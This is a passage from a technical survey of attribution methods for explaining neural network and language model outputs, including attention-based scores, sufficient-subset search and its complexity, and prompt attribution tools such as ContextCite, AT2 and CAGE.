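| Random scores | −0.01 | −0.07 | 0.03 |
| Gradient times input | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.56 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.23 | 4.05 | 0.68 |
| Attention rollout | −0.64 | −3.49 | 0.05 |
| Attention rollout weighted by gradients | 1.61 | 9.79 | 0.91 |
| CP-LRP | 1.72 | 7.85 | 0.50 |
| AttnLRP | 2.50 | 10.93 | 0.96 |

Attention rollout multiplies the attention weights of successive layers to estimate how much each input token reaches the output. On its own, it did worse than random scores on Llama 2. SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, also did worse than random on Wikipedia, at −2.22.

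*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows a theoretical weakness in AttnLRP, whose scores can depend on how a programmer arranges a calculation. Suppose a network computes 2 × 3 × 4 = 24, and the score is split equally at each multiplication. If the network multiplies 2 by 3 first, the three inputs get 6, 6 and 12. If it multiplies 3 by 4 first, they get 12, 6 and 6. The two networks always produce the same output, so their behaviour doesn't justify the difference. Integrated Gradients avoids this problem because it uses only the gradients of the overall function.

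You et al. also found that CP-LRP agreed better than AttnLRP with leave-one-out scores on BERT sentiment classifiers. Leave-one-out gives no credit to duplicated evidence, such as passages A and B, so this agreement alone does not make CP-LRP the better method. AttnLRP does better on tests that remove or restore many tokens. *Revisiting LRP* argues that earlier versions of LRP for transformers ignored the encoding of each token's position and therefore lost some of the relevance.

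### The dispute over attention weights

Attention weights are appealing as attribution scores because the model already computes them and they look like a measure of importance. *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) tested them on recurrent networks, an older type of language model that processes text word by word, first by comparing them with other measures of importance. For film reviews, the weights had a rank correlation of about 0.37 with gradients and 0.30 with leave-one-out scores. For posts about sport, both correlations were below 0.15.

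Jain and Wallace then looked for different attention weights that would give the same prediction. For one negative film review, the original weights emphasised the word "waste", but they found others that emphasised "was" and left the model's output at 0.01. They concluded that highlighting the words with high attention is misleading, since the two words cannot both be the main reason for the output.

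Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the comparison with other measures but rejected the argument from alternative weights. A trained part of the model computes the weights, so replacing them by hand creates a combination the model would not produce. Film reviews average 179 tokens and the classifier reduces each review to one number, so it is easy to find other weights that give the same result. They also argued that attention can provide a valid explanation even if it is not the only one.

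Wiegreffe and Pinter's experiments partly supported their argument. On two of the datasets, giving every word the same weight barely lowered performance, so those datasets were of little use for testing attention. They also gave the learned weights to a simpler model that processed each word in isolation. In detecting diabetes from hospital records, this model scored 0.753 on a scale from 0 to 1 with those weights, 0.699 with weights it learned itself, and 0.404 with equal weights. The learned weights therefore carried information about which words mattered. The simpler model scored only 0.503 with weights from a model they had trained to attend to different words, although on another medical task such weights worked as well as the originals.

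Part of the disagreement is about what counts as an explanation. For feature attribution, the comparison of attention weights with gradients and leave-one-out is the more relevant result, and both sides accept it. Attention weights can also mislead because a token with a high weight contributes little if its vector is close to zero, and because information reaches the output by routes other than attention. In later layers, a token's position may hold information from other words, as when the vector for "pool" produced a pool table.

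Recent work has tried to learn which attention weights to trust. A transformer has many attention heads, each with its own weights. In *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025) examined an answer about the length of a field goal in American football. One head put high weight on the three distances in the text that the answer mentioned, while two others put high weight on parts that seemed unrelated. Their method, AT2, removes random parts of the input in a set of training examples and learns a coefficient for each head to best predict the effects from the attention weights. It can then score the inputs for a new response using only the attention weights. AT2 performed about as well as methods that run many removals for every response, whereas a simple average over the heads was often inaccurate.

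*Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (2026) applies the same idea to regions of an image while a vision-language model is still writing its reasoning. The method learns from responses with correct final answers, so it is less clear how well its scores would explain a mistake.

More evidence against reading attention weights directly has also appeared. In *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, Dangal and Shakya (2026) increased the attention that small language models paid to articles, prepositions and punctuation by 16% to 24%. This had no clear effect on two models, a mixed effect on a third and possibly a harmful one on a fourth. The largest model had only about 3 billion parameters, and the experiment provides little evidence about attention to content words. Dangal and Shakya still describe the question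 as contested. The two lines of evidence are compatible, however. Attention weights can help predict the effect of removing a feature, but one has to actually remove features to learn how to read the weights.

### Cost and access

The methods require very different amounts of computation and access to the model. For n features and one output score, the approximate costs are:

| Method | Computation | Access |
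|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | One forward and one backward pass | Model internals |
| AttnLRP | One forward and one modified backward pass | Model internals, with a rule for each type of layer |
| Integrated Gradients | 20 to 300 forward and backward passes, sometimes 1,000 | Model internals |
| AT2 | Almost nothing extra, after training on many removals | Attention weights |
| Leave-one-out | n + 1 forward passes | Inputs and output probabilities |
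| Shapley values | About 100n forward passes | Inputs and output probabilities |

Backward passes use much more memory than forward passes because the software has to keep or recompute the results of every layer. Users of a commercial model that returns only text cannot run backward passes, so they have to remove features instead or study a similar open model.

Gradients save more computation when there are more features. With four passages, leave-one-out takes only five runs, so there is little reason to use gradients. With 10,000 tokens, it takes 10,001 runs, while a gradient still takes one backward pass. The advantage shrinks when each token of a long response needs a separate explanation, because each explanation requires its own backward pass. Leave-one-out can use a single run on a masked prompt to get the new probabilities of all the response's tokens. Tan and colleagues reduce the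 number of backward passes by processing several targets in one batch.

For a long prompt, one can also use a backward pass to find the sentences most likely to matter, then remove only those to measure their effect. When several documents cover the same event, Integrated Gradients or AttnLRP is probably a safer choice for the first step, because gradients at the full input can miss duplicated evidence.

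## Searching for the subset directly

Feature scores can be turned into a short list by ranking the features and keeping the top few. This fails in the bridge example, where the exact Shapley values rank A and B first, although C and D together do more to reproduce the answer. An alternative is to compare whole subsets and keep the best. This requires a precise criterion for when a subset is enough and a way to handle the large number of subsets.

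### Three kinds of sufficient subset

A subset S of the features is sufficient for a classifier's prediction if changing only the features outside S leaves the prediction the same. Bassan and colleagues' three standards for sufficiency differ in which changes they allow. Let x be the actual input, z the replacement values, and f(x_S; z) the predicted class when the features in S come from x and the rest from z.

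| Kind of sufficiency | Condition | Checking one subset |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | f(x_S; z) = f(x) for one chosen z, such as a mask token in every gap | One model run |
| Probabilistic | f(x_S; z) = f(x) with probability at least δ, when z comes from a chosen distribution | Many runs on sampled replacements, which give an estimate |
| Robust | f(x_S; z) = f(x) for every z within a distance ε of x | A mathematical proof |

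Generated text has no predicted class, but a threshold such as v(S) ≥ 0.8 can play the same role.

*On Computing Probabilistic Abductive Explanations* (Izza, Huang and colleagues, 2022) includes a small decision tree with three features for which the standards give different results. Keeping the first and third features guarantees the prediction whatever the second one is. Keeping only the third preserves the prediction for 15 of the 16 combinations of the other two, so the third feature alone is sufficient with a probability of 0.93, but not against every replacement. If the other two are set to a fixed baseline, the third feature is sufficient unless that baseline is the one exception.

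For robust sufficiency, a neural network verifier can provide the proof. This is a program that tries to show that no allowed change alters the prediction. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (2026) describes how to find sufficient subsets this way. The result depends heavily on the distance ε. When ε is small, the pixels outside S can change only slightly, so the rest of the photograph stays visible and a handful of pixels can pass the test without containing much evidence themselves.

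### The smallest subset and one that cannot be shrunk

Suppose a subset of the four passages is enough if v(S) is at least 0.5. The smallest such subsets are A alone and B alone. C and D together are also enough, and neither can be dropped, because the other alone scores 0. A subset is called subset-minimal if it is enough but no smaller part of it is. The smallest subsets that are enough always have this property, but a subset-minimal one can be larger than necessary. *Bound Propagation meets Constraint Simplification* (2026) points out that one input can also have several subset-minimal subsets.

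According to *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (2026), most methods for neural networks aim only for a subset-minimal answer. They typically start with all the features and go through them one at a time, deleting each if the remaining features still pass the test. This takes n checks, but the result depends on the order. Trying to delete the passages in the order A, B, C, D removes A and B and leaves C and D, while the order C, D, A, B leaves only B.

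Deletion also relies on monotonicity, meaning that adding a feature to a sufficient subset never makes it insufficient. Robust sufficiency is monotone because each feature added to S leaves one fewer that can change, but the other two kinds of sufficiency are not. Suppose a sentiment classifier rates "never fails to impress" and "impress" as positive, but "fails to impress" and "never impress" as negative. Deleting either "never" or "fails" changes the prediction, so the procedure keeps both, although "impress" alone would be enough. Izza and colleagues call such a subset locally minimal. In their experiments with decision trees and other fairly simple classifiers, locally minimal subsets were usually subset-minimal as well, so this problem may be uncommon.

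### Why no method can guarantee a small subset

A photograph divided into 64 regions has 7.6 million subsets of five regions, so trying them all is rarely practical. For neural networks in general, almost certainly no algorithm can find the smallest sufficient subset without checking most of the others, or even guarantee finding one reasonably close to the smallest.

The exact results compare this problem with others of known difficulty. The class NP contains problems whose solutions are quick to check, and NP-complete problems are the hardest in it. Nobody has a fast algorithm for any of them, where "fast" means that the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size. A fast algorithm for one would solve all of them and prove that P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. The classes Σ₂ᵖ and NP^PP contain NP, and researchers believe that their hardest problems are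 harder still. For networks built from ReLU units, a common type of artificial neuron, Bassan and colleagues prove the following, where n is the number of features and α is any positive number, however small:

| Kind of sufficiency | Finding the smallest subset | Coming within a given factor of its size |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | NP-complete | NP-hard for a factor of n^(1−α) |
| Probabilistic | NP^PP-hard | NP-hard for a factor of n^(1−α) |
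| Robust | Σ₂ᵖ-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-hard for a factor of n^(1/2−α) |

The differences come from how hard it is to check a candidate. For a fixed baseline, checking takes one model run, so all the difficulty lies in the number of candidates. For robust sufficiency, checking each candidate is a second hard problem, because it means ruling out every replacement that would change the prediction. For probabilistic sufficiency, Wäldchen, Macdonald and colleagues (2019) explain in *The Computational Complexity of Understanding Network Decisions* that checking requires computing the share of replacements that preserve the prediction.

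The probabilistic results go back to *A Rate-Distortion Framework for Explaining Neural Network Decisions* (Macdonald, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019), which considers features with two possible values and uniformly random replacements. For any δ of at least 1/2 and below 1, the paper shows that deciding whether a sufficient subset of at most k features exists is NP^PP-complete. It also proves that, unless P = NP, no fast algorithm can always come within a factor of n^(1−α) of the smallest size. Keeping every feature gives a factor of at most n, so a fast algorithm can't guarantee a much better result than that. With 10,000 features and α = 0.1, n^(1−α) is about 4,000.

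Their proof turns an NP-complete problem, deciding whether any assignment of true and false satisfies a logical formula, into an attribution problem. It constructs a classifier that outputs 1 if the input satisfies the formula or if every switch in a very long list is on. In the input under study, all features are on. If some assignment satisfies the formula, a fairly small set of features is enough to produce that assignment with high probability. If none does, the set must include almost every switch in the list. An algorithm that could always tell these two cases apart would therefore determine whether the formula can be satisfied.

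Sampling removes only part of the difficulty. Wäldchen and colleagues consider a version of the problem that ignores probabilities just below δ, so a sample of replacements is enough to check a candidate subset, but the size of the smallest subset remains just as hard to approximate.

Settling for a subset-minimal answer makes the search easier in some cases, which *Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026) attributes to monotonicity. Deletion finds a subset-minimal answer for a decision tree in polynomial time if the prediction has to stay the same under every replacement. If the prediction only has to stay the same with a certain probability, finding one for a single prediction is NP-hard for both decision trees and neural networks.

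The same paper shows that the problem becomes tractable again if one asks which features are enough on average over a whole dataset. An extra feature can make one particular prediction less certain, as "never" does with "impress", but it can't do so on average, so deletion works. If the features are independent, fast algorithms can also come within a bounded factor of the smallest size. But these results concern global importance. For a single prediction, *Unifying Formal Explanations* proves that no fast algorithm can guarantee a bounded factor unless P = NP.

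These are worst-case results for networks built to encode logical puzzles, so a trained image classifier may be much easier to explain. Some restricted models avoid the difficulty altogether. A basic neural additive model computes a separate function of each feature and adds up the results, so its features don't interact. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* notes that the number of verifier queries needed to find the smallest provably sufficient subset for such a model grows only linearly with the number of features. This shortcut doesn't work for large language models and vision-language models, so researchers have to use heuristics and judge those heuristics by the subsets they find.

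### Greedy search

Greedy search, the most common heuristic, builds the subset one feature at a time. It tries every feature alone and keeps the best, then tries each remaining feature alongside it, and so on. Ordering all n features takes n + (n − 1) + … + 1 = n(n + 1)/2 evaluations, or 2,080 for 64 regions. Stopping after five regions takes 310.

Greedy search has a guarantee if the score is submodular, which means that a feature never adds more to a larger subset than to a smaller one inside it:

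v(S∪{i}) − v(S) ≥ v(T∪{i}) − v(T), whenever S ⊆ T and i is not in T

Passages that repeat each other behave this way. If v is also monotone and starts at 0, greedy search with k features reaches at least 1 − (1 − 1/k)ᵏ of the best possible score for k features. At each step, adding every member of the best subset would close the remaining gap to the best score, so at least one member closes at least 1/k of it alone. The guaranteed share is 75% for k = 2 and falls towards 1 − 1/e, about 63%, as k grows.

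In the bridge example, passages C and D together are enough, but greedy search starts with A or B because each scores 0.6 alone, while C and D each score 0. Suppose it takes A. Adding any second passage leaves the score at 0.6, so a search that stops when nothing helps would end there. If the search continues and breaks the tie by adding C, then adding D raises the score to 0.9 with three passages. If it breaks the tie by adding B, it ends up with all four.

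With two passages, greedy search therefore gets 0.6 out of a possible 0.9, or 67%, which is below the guaranteed 75%. The guarantee does not apply here because the score is monotone but not submodular. D adds nothing to an empty prompt but adds 0.9 to a prompt that contains C.

Using the sum of sufficiency and necessity breaks the tie, but the search then adds A, C, B and D in that order, so the answer's probability reaches 0.9 only with the full prompt.

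The search can also work backwards, repeatedly deleting the passage whose removal lowers v(S) least. This removes A and B and leaves C and D, which is the right answer for a threshold of 0.8. For a threshold of 0.5, it ends with the same pair, although A alone would be enough. Working backwards also takes more evaluations than working forwards when the answer is a small subset. Reducing 64 regions to five takes 2,065 evaluations, compared with 310 for adding five regions one at a time.

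### The missing guarantee for image regions

*Less is More* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) applies greedy search to image regions and justifies it by submodularity. Its score has four parts: how certain the model is about the kept regions, how much these regions differ from each other, how closely they match the target class (sufficiency), and how poorly the removed regions match it (necessity). The paper presents a proof that the whole score is submodular, assuming each added region contributes to the explanation.

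They also used the search on bird photographs that a classifier had misidentified, looking for regions that would make it more confident in the correct species. The highest confidence they reached averaged 0.45, compared with 0.25 for the earlier attribution method whose maps they started from. Hiding the rest of the picture raised the classifier's confidence in the correct species, which suggests that something in the hidden part had misled it.

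The theoretical justification does not apply to the standard objective, the sum of sufficiency and necessity. Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) show in *PhaseWin* that this sum can't be submodular unless every feature contributes a fixed amount. Adding a feature to S changes the sum by exactly as much as adding it to all the other features outside S. In the bridge example, adding A to an empty prompt raises the sum from 0.1 to 0.7, and adding A to B, C and D raises it from 1.3 to 1.9. A feature therefore contributes as much when added last as when added first. Under submodularity, its contribution can never grow as other features are added, so it can't shrink either, because it would have to grow again to return to its starting value. If every contribution is constant, the features don't interact, and one could simply sort them by their individual scores.

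Greedy search still works well in practice. Gu and colleagues tested it on CLIP, used here as a classifier, by restoring regions in the chosen order and averaging the class probability across the steps. Greedy search scored 0.824, against 0.676 for the best method without a search and 0.421 for gradients integrated along a path. The comparison favours greedy search because it picks each region by almost the same measure as the test. Even so, the result shows that the missing guarantee matters less on ordinary photographs than the bridge example might suggest.

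### PhaseWin

Most of the computation in greedy search goes to retesting weak candidates. PhaseWin reduces this by working in phases. At the start of each phase, it tests every remaining region, accepts the best one, and compares the other regions' gains with that region's gain. It puts strong candidates in a pool, defers weaker ones to the next phase, and discards very weak ones. Within the pool, PhaseWin retests only a few leading candidates at a time, and it starts a new phase once their gains have fallen too far.

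On CLIP, with images of about 50 regions, PhaseWin needed 872 model runs on average instead of 1,736, and its score of 0.799 was 97% of greedy search's. On a version of CLIP with a different image network, its score was 92% of greedy search's. In theory, the number of runs grows linearly with the number of regions, assuming that an image consists of a limited number of meaningful blocks and that most of the gain comes from the first region in each block.

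Eliminating features early is risky when some matter only in combination. If PhaseWin scored features by sufficiency alone, its first scan in the bridge example would give C and D a gain of 0, and it would discard both. Its actual objective also includes necessity, which gives C and D a gain of 0.3 each, half that of A or B, so PhaseWin would normally keep them.

### TRACE: sampling whole subsets

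A search that adds one region at a time never compares C and D as a pair with A and B as a pair. In later work, Gu and colleagues therefore search directly among masks of a fixed size k. Their method, TRACE, is a version of the cross-entropy method, a general technique for difficult optimisation problems:

1. Give every region the same sampling score.
2. Draw a batch of masks by adding random noise to the scores and taking the k regions with the highest totals, so that every mask has exactly k regions.
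3. Run the model on each mask and select the best-performing ones.
4. Raise the sampling scores of regions that appear often among these masks, lower the others, and draw a new batch.

After a set number of rounds, TRACE returns the best mask it has tested. The number of model runs does not depend on the number of regions. Gu and colleagues give a theoretical estimate for five rounds of 32 masks, or 160 runs. If 0.5% of random masks score at least 80% of the optimum, random sampling has a 55% chance of finding one. If each round raises the odds of drawing such a mask by half, that chance rises to 88%. The actual improvement in the odds depends on the picture.

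In the bridge example with k = 2, there are only six pairs, so a single batch of 32 masks would almost certainly include C and D together. The right combination is harder to find in larger inputs. With 64 regions, a random five-region mask has about a 0.5% chance of containing a particular pair and only a 0.024% chance of containing a particular group of three. If three regions had no effect unless all were present, 160 random masks would have less than a 4% chance of including the full group, and no earlier successes would guide the sampling. TRACE is therefore better suited to combinations whose parts already help a little.

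The mask can also serve as a starting point for greedy search when one needs a full ordering. On CLIP with 64 regions, this raised the score for correctly classified images from 0.843 to 0.868, with slightly fewer model runs than greedy search alone. But with a different image network, the mask did worse than CoPAIR, a simpler initialiser that groups neighbouring regions and tests pairs of groups.

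### What counts as a repair

Gu and colleagues also tested TRACE on hallucinated objects. They used RePOPE, a relabelled set of yes/no questions about whether an object appears in a photograph, and the repair protocol from EAGLE, the method that traced a hallucinated snowboard to a surfboard. A case counts as repaired if the model gives the corrected answer when it is given the photograph with the chosen mask applied. TRACE provides only one mask per case.

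| Method | Masks per case | Qwen2.5-VL-3B, 270 cases | LLaVA-1.5, 300 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-CAM | Whole series | 69.63% | 68.33% |
| IGOS++ | Whole series | 72.59% | 70.33% |
| CoPAIR | One | 84.44% | 82.67% |
| TRACE | One | 94.44% | 96.00% |

LLaVA-CAM and IGOS++ use the model's internals to produce a map of the image. For these two, the test tries a series of masks, adding regions in order of importance, and counts a repair by any mask in the series. TRACE therefore did better with fewer attempts. It took 16 seconds per case on Qwen2.5-VL-3B and 22 seconds on LLaVA-1.5. On the larger model, it needed 13.4 GB of memory, compared with 93.9 GB for IGOS++, because it requires no backward passes.

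A repair shows that some view of the photograph leads to the right answer, but it is weaker evidence about what caused the wrong one. Covering part of a picture may make a model more likely to answer that an object is absent, whether or not the covered part caused the error. This can't be the whole explanation, because the series of masks for LLaVA-CAM and IGOS++ included nearly empty pictures and still failed in about 30% of cases. The search may also have exploited the model's odd responses to masked pictures. Comparing the results with those of an equally thorough search for a wrong answer would help to separate these possibilities.

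The repair rates also don't mean that TRACE could correct a model in everyday use, because one has to know the right answer to search for a mask that produces it. This is less of a problem for diagnosis, since someone investigating a false snowboard already knows there isn't one. One also has to choose k in advance, and because the sampling is random, two searches may return different masks.

### Models that select their own subset

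All these searches start over for every input. Another approach does most of the computation during training. Two of its forerunners, Anchors (2018) and Sufficient Input Subsets (2019), look for small sufficient subsets in models that are already trained, but both are slow on large inputs. On film reviews, Anchors failed to finish within ten minutes in 20% of cases.

In sufficient subset training, the network has two outputs: the usual prediction, and a number between 0 and 1 for each feature. The features with a number of at least 0.5 form the subset. During training, the network processes every example twice, first complete and then with the features outside the subset replaced. Bassan and colleagues minimise the sum of three terms:

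L = L_pred + λ·L_faith + ξ·L_card

L_pred penalises wrong predictions, L_faith penalises masked predictions that differ from the original, and L_card penalises large subsets. The weights λ and ξ set the balance between these terms. Baseline sufficiency replaces the features outside the subset with fixed values, while probabilistic sufficiency replaces them with random ones. For robust sufficiency, an algorithm searches for the most harmful small change to those features.

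The results below compare this approach with the two earlier approaches, which explained ordinary networks. "Preserved" is the share of test inputs whose prediction stayed the same after the replacement.

| Task | Method | Share of input kept | Preserved | Time per input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, baseline | Anchors | 9.0% | 16.1% | 0.11 s |
| | Sufficient Input Subsets | 2.4% | 46.1% | 4.3 s |
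| | Sufficient subset training | 23.7% | 96.5% | About 0.000001 s |
| Film reviews, baseline | Anchors | 1.1% | 39.6% | 22 s |
| | Sufficient Input Subsets | 22.6% | 97.9% | 15 s |
| | Sufficient subset training | 29.0% | 98.1% | About 0.001 s |
| ImageNet photographs, robust | Anchors | 20.3% | 88.9% | 119 s |
| | Sufficient Input Subsets | 0.15% | 77.3% | 262 s |
| | Sufficient subset training | 0.46% | 80.9% | About 0.0001 s |

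The gain in speed is very large, but the subsets are not always better. On film reviews, Sufficient Input Subsets found smaller subsets that preserved almost as many predictions. On ImageNet, Anchors preserved more predictions, but with much larger subsets. The robustness figures come from attacks that search for a harmful change, so a subset that survives has passed a difficult test but has not been proven robust.

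The small robust subsets are easy to misread because the attack could change each pixel by at most 0.12, which leaves most of the picture recognisable. On handwritten digits, 1.4% of the pixels were enough under this test, while a network trained for a blank baseline kept 23.7%. The baseline result is more relevant to someone who wants to know which part of a picture could produce the prediction by itself.

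With random replacements, the subset for a digit shrank to 0.65% of the image, about five pixels, yet preserved 99% of predictions. Five pixels of handwriting would not normally identify a digit. The same network selects the subset and then reads the masked image, so it may have learned to encode its answer in its choice of pixels. The subset would still meet the definition of sufficiency, but it would explain little about how the network recognises digits in complete images.

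Training takes at least twice as much computation as usual, and more for the robust version. It can also reduce accuracy, which fell by 4.7% on ImageNet, about 2% on a set of small photographs, and less than 1% on the two text tasks. Accuracy rose slightly for the robust and random versions on digits. Developers building a new classifier may accept these drawbacks to get an explanation with every prediction.

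## Attributing a language model's answer to its prompt

A prompt can contain far more text than anyone would want to check by hand. In one dataset that Cohen-Wang and colleagues used to test ContextCite, each question comes with a whole Wikipedia article, which has 166 sentences on average and 872 at most. To find out which of those sentences led to a particular claim in the answer, one can proceed as follows:

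1. Split the prompt into sources, such as documents or sentences, and decide which parts always stay in place (usually the question and any standing instructions).
2. Fix the answer. If only one sentence of it is in doubt, explain that sentence and hold the text before it constant.
3. Run the model on versions of the prompt with some sources missing, and record how probable the original sentence is each time.
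4. Fit a simple model to these results to get a score for each source, or search them for a small subset that preserves the sentence.
5. Remove the top sources together and check that the sentence really becomes less probable.

Only the sources can receive credit, which avoids the self-attribution fallacy. Almost any removal-based method can supply the scores, including SPEX and ProxySPEX if the sources are likely to interact. The final check takes one extra run and can catch serious mistakes. In the bridge example, passages A and B have the highest Shapley values, but removing both leaves the answer's probability at 0.9.

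### Re-scoring the answer or generating a new one

This procedure re-scores an answer the model has already given. An alternative is to have the model write a new answer to each shortened prompt and compare it with the original answer. The two methods can give different results for two reasons.

Re-scoring can credit a passage that affects only the wording of an answer. Suppose the original answer was "The bridge opened in 1932", and without passage A the model would write "It has been open since 1932". The claim is the same, but the original words are less probable without passage A, so re-scoring gives the passage some credit.

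Re-scoring also holds the answer's text constant. When the answer derives the bridge's opening year from "1928" and "four years", those words stay in place even after C and D are removed. A new answer would be generated without those facts and might give a different year or none.

Re-scoring the existing answer is therefore better for finding out where a given sentence came from, while generating new answers is better for deciding whether to delete a document. Generating new answers also takes longer, because the model has to produce them token by token, whereas it can score an existing answer in a single pass.

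Whether a test re-scores the original text or has the model generate new text can change which attribution method looks best. Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues (2026), in *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates*, had Llama-3.1-8B write short biographies from lists of facts. They then selected the facts behind a sentence either by simple word matching or with a neural network they had trained. They compared the selections by computing v(S) − v(U∖S), the score with only the selected facts minus the score without them. With re-scoring, word matching scored 0.725 against the network's 0.124. When the model wrote new biographies and another model judged whether they implied the original sentence, the network did better, at 0.108 against 0.060. Re-scoring does not fully explain word matching's advantage, because word matching also did better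 (0.240 against 0.023) when the researchers measured how similar the sentences in the new biographies were to the original one.

### ContextCite

ContextCite applies the procedure with random masks and a linear fit. Each mask keeps every sentence with a probability of one half, independently of the others, and the text of the remaining sentences is simply deleted. For each shortened prompt, ContextCite computes the probability p of the original statement and converts it to log-odds:

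log-odds = log( p / (1 − p) )

A probability can't go below 0 or above 1, so a straight line fits it badly near those limits. Log-odds, which have no limits, are 0 for a probability of 0.5, 2.2 for 0.9 and 4.6 for 0.99. Long statements usually have very small probabilities, and for these the log-odds nearly equal the log-probability.

The last step is to fit a linear model with the Lasso and use the model's coefficients as the scores. The result is much like LIME with equal weights for all masks.

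Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that 32 masks were usually enough, even for prompts with more than 32 sentences. An ordinary regression would need at least as many masks as sentences, but the Lasso can work with fewer because most statements depend on only a handful of sentences. In theory, the number of masks required grows in proportion to the number of sentences that matter, but only logarithmically with the total number, so adding irrelevant text to a prompt requires few extra masks.

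The Antarctica weather example shows why this works. The log-odds under random masks fell into four clusters, depending on which of the two important sentences the prompt still contained. Removing both sentences changed the log-odds by about the sum of the changes from removing each one alone, so a linear model with two large coefficients described the results well.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues estimate that the method takes 32 times as much compute as generating the answer. The 32 runs are independent, so they can run in parallel, and they can be reused for every statement in the answer. Leave-one-out would need 167 runs for an article of 166 sentences.

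The ContextCite paper tested the method on Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini, with up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets: questions about Wikipedia articles, questions that require several documents, and summaries of news articles. One test removed the one, three or five highest-scoring sentences and measured the fall in the statement's log-probability. The other predicted the effect of each new random mask by adding up the scores of the sentences it kept, then compared the order of these predictions with the order of the actual probabilities.

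With 32 masks, ContextCite matched or beat leave-one-out, average attention weights, gradients, and a simple measure of similarity between each source and the statement. More masks improved its results. Average attention came close to ContextCite on Llama-3-8B but did poorly on Phi-3-mini. When the sources were single words, ContextCite's predictions for new masks were less accurate, possibly because words depend on each other more than sentences do.

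Answers also improved when the model received only the text that ContextCite scored highest and answered the question again. Cohen-Wang and colleagues suggest that the model sometimes finds the right sentences the first time but misreads them because of the irrelevant text around them. Shortening the prompt can fix that kind of error, but it can't help if the model relied on the wrong sentences.

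### Where the linear model fails

Cohen-Wang and colleagues expect ContextCite to have trouble when several sources contain the same information. For example, a linear fit to the log-odds of all 16 subsets in the bridge example, without the Lasso's penalty, gives A and B weights of 1.88 each and C and D weights of 1.52 each. Log-odds are undefined at a probability of 0, so this calculation assumes the answer has a probability of 0.01 when the passages give no usable evidence.

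A linear fit to the probabilities gave all four passages the same score. Fitting the log-odds instead gives A and B higher scores because going from 1% to 60% is a step of 5.0 in log-odds, while going from 60% to 90% is a step of only 1.8. These scores imply that A and B together should make the answer more probable than C and D do (3.75 against 3.04), but the probability is 60% with A and B and 90% with C and D.

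To catch such errors, Cohen-Wang and colleagues recommend setting aside a few masks and checking whether the scores predict their effects. This check is more general than removing the top sources because it also tests prompts that are missing other combinations of sources.

Deleting sentences can also change the meaning of those that remain. In "John lives in Boston. Charlie lives in New York. He sometimes visits San Francisco", deleting the second sentence makes "he" refer to John instead of Charlie. Removing whole documents mostly avoids this problem.

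ContextCite also holds the earlier part of the answer constant, so it can miss the source of a statement that follows from a previous one. If the model writes "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old", ContextCite may find a source for the year of birth but none for the age.

### AT2

ContextCite starts from scratch for every answer. Its successor is AT2 (Attribution with Attention), the method that learns a coefficient for each attention head. The score of a source s is:

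score(s) = Σₕ θₕ · aₕ(s)

Here aₕ(s) is the attention from the statement to the source in attention head h, averaged over the statement's tokens and summed over the source's tokens. The coefficient θₕ measures how useful that head is for attribution. All the coefficients start equal, so AT2 begins as a plain average of the attention weights. Training then adjusts the coefficients to maximize the correlation between the sums of the scores and the log-odds under random masks.

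Cohen-Wang and colleagues trained AT2 on 2,000 examples with 32 masks each, which took about 64,000 runs of the model. ContextCite could explain 2,000 answers with the same number of runs, so AT2 is worth training only for a model that people will use heavily. After training, AT2 scores an answer in less than half the time of one run, even if the software has to recompute attention weights it did not store.

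In tests on 400 examples from each of several datasets, AT2 performed as well as linear models fitted to at least 32 removals per example, and it always beat gradients. Its lead over average attention was especially clear on Phi-3.5-mini. Coefficients learned from a general collection of instructions worked about as well as those learned from the task itself, so users may not need to retrain AT2 for each new kind of document.

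AT2 also worked better for shortening prompts. On 4,000 questions that required combining two passages, keeping only the passages with the highest AT2 scores improved the answers more than keeping those chosen by a linear model fitted to 32 removals.

Because AT2 relies on attention weights, users can't apply it to most commercial models. It also predicts the effect of removing several sources by adding up their scores, so duplicated passages are still a problem.

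### Following the prompt through the model's reasoning

When a model writes out its reasoning before it answers, much of the prompt's influence passes through that reasoning. Cohen-Wang and colleagues used AT2 to find which sentences of the reasoning influenced the final response of a small DeepSeek model. To trace the response back to the prompt, one also has to find which parts of the prompt influenced those sentences.

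*Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* presents CAGE (Context Attribution via Graph Explanations), a method that links the attributions of successive pieces of generated text into a graph. The attributions can come from any ordinary method, such as gradients or occlusion. For each generated piece, CAGE sets negative scores to zero and rescales the rest to add up to 1. Each score is then the share of that piece's credit assigned to an earlier piece.

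Take the answer "Work began in 1928 and took four years, so the bridge opened in 1932". Suppose that "1928" came entirely from passage C and "four years" entirely from passage D. The year 1932 owes 0.1 each to A and B, and 0.4 each to the two earlier facts in the answer. CAGE passes the credit of those facts back to their own sources:

| Credit for "1932" | A | B | C | D | "1928" | "four years" |
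|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Traced back to the prompt | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | – | – |

If one looked only at direct credit to the prompt, A and B would seem to be the only sources. For longer reasoning, CAGE adds up every path through the graph. If M is the table of direct shares, the total influence is:

M + M² + M³ + … = M(I − M)⁻¹

M² covers paths with one intermediate piece of text, M³ covers paths with two, and so on. The sum always ends because text can influence only what comes after it. Computing M takes most of the computation, and explaining any part of the answer afterward takes little more. Yuan and colleagues likewise compute their scores once and reuse them for every token when they trace reasoning about images.

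The tests covered four models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 3 families, five attribution methods and three datasets that required several steps of reasoning. They compared each method's direct scores for the prompt with the results of the same method combined with CAGE. Average improvements reached 40%, and the largest single improvement was 134%. This is good evidence that indirect influence matters, because both versions used the same underlying scores and differed only in the tracing.

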